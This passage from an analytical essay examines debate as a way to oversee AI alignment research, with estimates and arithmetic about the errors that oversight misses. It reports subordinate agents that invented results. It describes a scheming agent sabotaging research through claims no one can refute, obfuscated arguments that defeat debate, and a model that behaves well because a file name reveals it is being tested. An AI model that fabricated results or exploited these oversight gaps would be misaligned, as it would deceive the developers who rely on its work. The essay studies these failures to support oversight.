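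Most of Nguyen's other objections were also easy to show. The paper's main text and an appendix describe different statistical tests for raising the alarm. The method the paper recommends was either the same as a method in one earlier paper or part of a method in another.

The second paper is about whether researchers can map and adjust a chatbot's personality by changing the model's internal weights. David Africa, who reviewed it, objected that the agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. A debater could show this problem with two quotations. Africa also thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits, and noted that its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. He also objected that the approach solves no clear problem, which is much harder to settle with an exhibit.

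Kirgis and colleagues list eight main criticisms of the two papers. By a rough sorting, five can be supported with a short piece of evidence, and the other three concern importance or clarity. Even with such evidence, the judge has to decide how serious the problem is. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

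The agents' measured results caused much less trouble. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check this work, caught all five before they reached the final draft.

Both rejections therefore had short justifications, but this is weak evidence about alignment research in general. Even if Kirgis and colleagues had picked the two papers at random, the true share of rejections without a short justification could be as high as 84%. Only the personality paper is close to alignment research. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The biggest limitation is that both papers were poor. A careful paper with a false conclusion would better test whether reviewers can find a short justification for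 rejecting it.

Kirgis and colleagues also cite a larger body of evidence on judging research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. If both committees got the clear cases right and tossed a coin on the rest, they tossed a coin on about half of the papers. Some disagreements probably arose because one committee missed a visible flaw, so the share of decisions that no brief argument could settle should be less than half.

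### An estimate for alignment research

An estimate for alignment research has to combine evidence from elsewhere with some guesses. As before, the judge has ten minutes. The judge also has the code, data and logs, since a developer supervising its own AI researchers could require access to them.

A range of 0% to 10% seems reasonable for measured results. The lower end matches what Carlisle could do with patient records, and the upper end allows for manipulation that leaves no trace.

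For interpretations, the range is 25% to 75%. The lower figure is the rate at which the NeurIPS committees disagreed, and the upper is the highest estimate for whether a scientific effect is real when authors share their data. The true figure may be nearer the lower end where experiments are quick, because a debater who can train a small model in half an hour can produce a new refutation during the debate. Someone disputing a drug trial usually can't do this.

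The range for conceptual claims, 50% to 100%, is a guess. Some of these claims contradict themselves or have a simple counterexample, but many depend on how systems that don't exist yet will behave.

| Mix of questions | Share without a short refutation |
|---|---|
| 60% measured results, 30% interpretations, 10% conceptual claims | 13% to 39% |
| 20% measured results, 40% interpretations, 40% conceptual claims | 30% to 72% |

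The first mix might suit a team that improves models against benchmarks, and the second might suit a team deciding whether a new model is safe to release. The two mixes give a range of roughly 10% to 70%, which is based on less evidence than the ranges for code, science or policy.

### The case that hard questions are different

An average over all questions may understate the problem, because developers would use debate mainly where easier checks have failed. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions lack an argument small or robust enough to verify. They reason partly that people know things in broadly two ways, by working through them step by step or by learning from many examples. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge, but an expert with the second kind often has no chain of steps to offer a layperson.

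*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* raises the same concern about AI research, where a researcher's taste and plans may be hard to defend by deduction. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, also raises the reverse concern, that a false claim may have a convincing deductive argument. For example, a debater could switch between two meanings of a term, as in the iceberg debate, but use each meaning in a separate branch of the argument. A judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice the switch.

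Barnes and Christiano see two ways to supervise decisions like these. Developers could accept only a class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find. Or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data, without debating each case. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a version of the second approach, citing Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Developers would need to understand generalisation well enough to predict when training on checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this transfer directly without some way to evaluate the uncheckable tasks.

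Important decisions may also be harder to correct later. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. If a developer wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, there might be no clear evidence of the mistake until the model causes a disaster.

None of this establishes how often oversight questions depend on claims that cannot be briefly refuted. But the first part of the argument, that checks that take little effort leave the hard cases unresolved, can be worked out.

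### How cheap checks concentrate the problem

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) depend on claims that cannot be briefly refuted. Simple checks, such as running tests or asking a second model to read the answer, settle 90% of the other 950 questions but none of these 50. That leaves 145 unsettled questions, and the 50 now make up about 34% of them.

In general, if a share *u* of questions turn on unrefutable claims and cheap checks settle a share *c* of the rest, the share among the questions left over is *u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)). Varying both inputs gives the following:

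| Share among all questions | Checks settle 50% of the rest | Checks settle 90% | Checks settle 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |
| 40% | 57% | 87% | 99% |

The quality of the checks matters as much as the starting share of unrefutable questions. A developer with very good checks that starts with 1% unrefutable questions ends up with a higher share of them than a developer with weak checks that starts with 20%.

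A high share of unrefutable questions among those left unsettled isn't always bad news. When the checks improve from 90% to 99%, the share rises from 34% to 84% because the number of unsettled questions falls from 145 to about 60, while the same 50 remain unrefutable. A developer who tracked only the share could mistake better checking for a worsening problem.

The calculation assumes that cheap checks never settle a question that turns on an unrefutable claim. But they sometimes can, because an unrefutable claim can be true and have a short proof, such as an input that crashes a function. If cheap checks settled half of the 50 questions, the share among those left would be 21%. If they settled 90% of both kinds of question, the share would stay at 5%. The argument about hard cases therefore works only to the extent that cheap checks do better on refutable claims than on unrefutable ones.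 That is likely for tests and error searches, but less certain for checks that mainly confirm true claims.

In alignment research, the checks that take little effort are reruns and searches of code and logs. If these settle every measured result, the share of remaining questions that depend on claims that cannot be briefly refuted is 31% to 81% in the first mix above and 38% to 88% in the second.

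Training can concentrate errors in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a system trained to win human approval will stop making the mistakes that reviewers catch, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss. If 5% of a system's errors are initially unrefutable, and training removes 90% of the others, unrefutable errors make up 34% of those left. Total errors fall by about 86%, but the typical remaining error is harder for a reviewer to refute.

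### When checking is easier than doing

One reply is that judging research is much easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes a model that writes a whole code base. People would struggle to review it because they are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can far more easily tell whether it is real. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that a Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and that a team may spend years writing the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

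These examples work because they offer something to point to. Anyone can see that a website loads photographs, but not that it is free of security holes. Checking work can even be harder than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A programmer can also keep to techniques she understands, while her reviewer has to review whatever she submits. He could refuse code he can't follow, but that would be another rule that rejects some good work to keep out bad.

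The AI-written papers offer some support for Leike's view. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in around fifteen rounds of revision, even though the agents could not write a better paper. Because neither paper deserved to be accepted, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or simply rejects everything. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts.

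### When a hard question splits into easier ones

Another reply is that a question can be hard as a whole but easy in parts, as with the count of primes. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting a question helps as long as people can judge each part better than the whole, but they doubt that this is always possible in alignment research. For example, assessing whether a model is scheming might involve deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned smaller model is. That question is narrower, but experts may still disagree about it, and a mistake could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

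The assessments of the parts also have to be combined. In the case of the ten papers, a judge could assess each one correctly and still reach the wrong total by treating them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight methods, including debate, don't handle this well. They suggest having an AI system run a small number of new experiments designed to capture what a large body of research has shown. People would then have fewer results to combine, and the developer could test the new experiments by asking another system to predict the original findings from them.

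A limit on sensitivity would simply reject a conclusion that rests on too many fragile claims, but new experiments might support it with fewer.

### When the refutation exists but is hard to find

A question may also remain open after quick checks because nobody has looked hard enough. In the SPOT collection of errors in published papers, Gemini's more thorough search found at least ten errors that its single reading had missed, so these were hard to find but possible to point out. Barnes and Christiano likewise mention mathematical proofs that people believed for years before somebody found the mistake.

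Bowkis and colleagues give an example that could easily happen in alignment research. An AI agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could see the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. If someone does check, the file name is enough evidence for the judge.

In the calculation above, 95 of the 145 leftover questions have a short refutation if the claim is false, but the quick checks didn't settle them. A debate between strong systems could help with all 95, about two thirds of the questions a developer would bring to it. The reply from search therefore weakens the conclusion that debate fails on hard questions, but it doesn't apply to the other 50.

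The two groups are difficult to tell apart. When two debaters fail to find a flaw, the claim may be true, the flaw may be hard to find, or it may be too spread out for anyone to show briefly. Only later discoveries distinguish the second case from the others, one question at a time. Obfuscated arguments add to the difficulty because the dishonest side can deliberately turn a question from the first group into one that neither debater can settle.

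### How many failures an oversight scheme could tolerate

Whether a share of 5% or 34% is acceptable depends on what happens when debate fails. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre. The agent might work for 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and then send back a paper. The developer keeps training the agent through debates about its actions and resets the data centre after each run.

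The sketch uses ε for the largest share of the agent's actions that could be wrong, and Z for the number of bad actions needed for serious sabotage, such as a convincing paper with false results. The sketch assumes every error does as much harm as possible, because nobody can tell which errors the debates miss. The developer then has to show that the agent is very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run.

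The sketch gives no values for ε or Z, but an example shows how strict the requirement can be. Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions and sabotage takes 20 bad ones. With an error rate of 0.1%, the developer should expect ten bad actions, and if errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. With an error rate of 0.2%, that chance is over 50%. A scheming agent would not spread its errors at random, so the developer has reason to want an even lower rate.

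If 5% of the agent's actions depended on unrefutable claims and it lied about all of them, it would carry out 500 bad actions, 25 times as many as it needs. To keep bad actions within 0.1% of the total, it could lie about no more than 2% of those claims. If 34% of its actions depended on such claims, the limit would be about 0.3%. So if debate accepts claims that nobody refutes, even the low end of the estimates for alignment research is far too high to rely on debate alone against a scheming agent.

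The requirement is much looser if debate gives no answer in such cases. According to the sketch, prover-estimator debate does this when a question has no stable argument. A developer could tolerate losing 5% of answers, but losing 34% would seriously hamper long projects. If a project needs answers to 20 questions in a row, and each question independently has a 5% chance of going unanswered, the chance of getting all 20 answers is about 36%. If 34% go unanswered, that chance falls to about 0.02%, and the developer would constantly have to work around missing answers.

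Repeating debates doesn't solve the problem of false claims that cannot be briefly refuted. Under the sketch's plan, the developer uses the final paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate misses an ordinary flaw 30% of the time, five independent debates will all miss it only 0.24% of the time. But a flaw that nobody can briefly show will pass all five. If 5% of false papers have such a flaw, no number of debates can catch more than 95% of false papers.

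The sketch applies only to low-stakes settings, where serious harm takes many bad actions. If a single error could be catastrophic, keeping the chance of any error in 10,000 decisions below 1% would require an error rate of about one in a million. The sketch suggests that people may be less likely to misjudge severe errors than minor ones, which would make the errors that get through less dangerous. But Bowkis and colleagues' point about training suggests that errors will concentrate wherever human judgement is weakest, however severe they are. No experiment has tested which effect is stronger.
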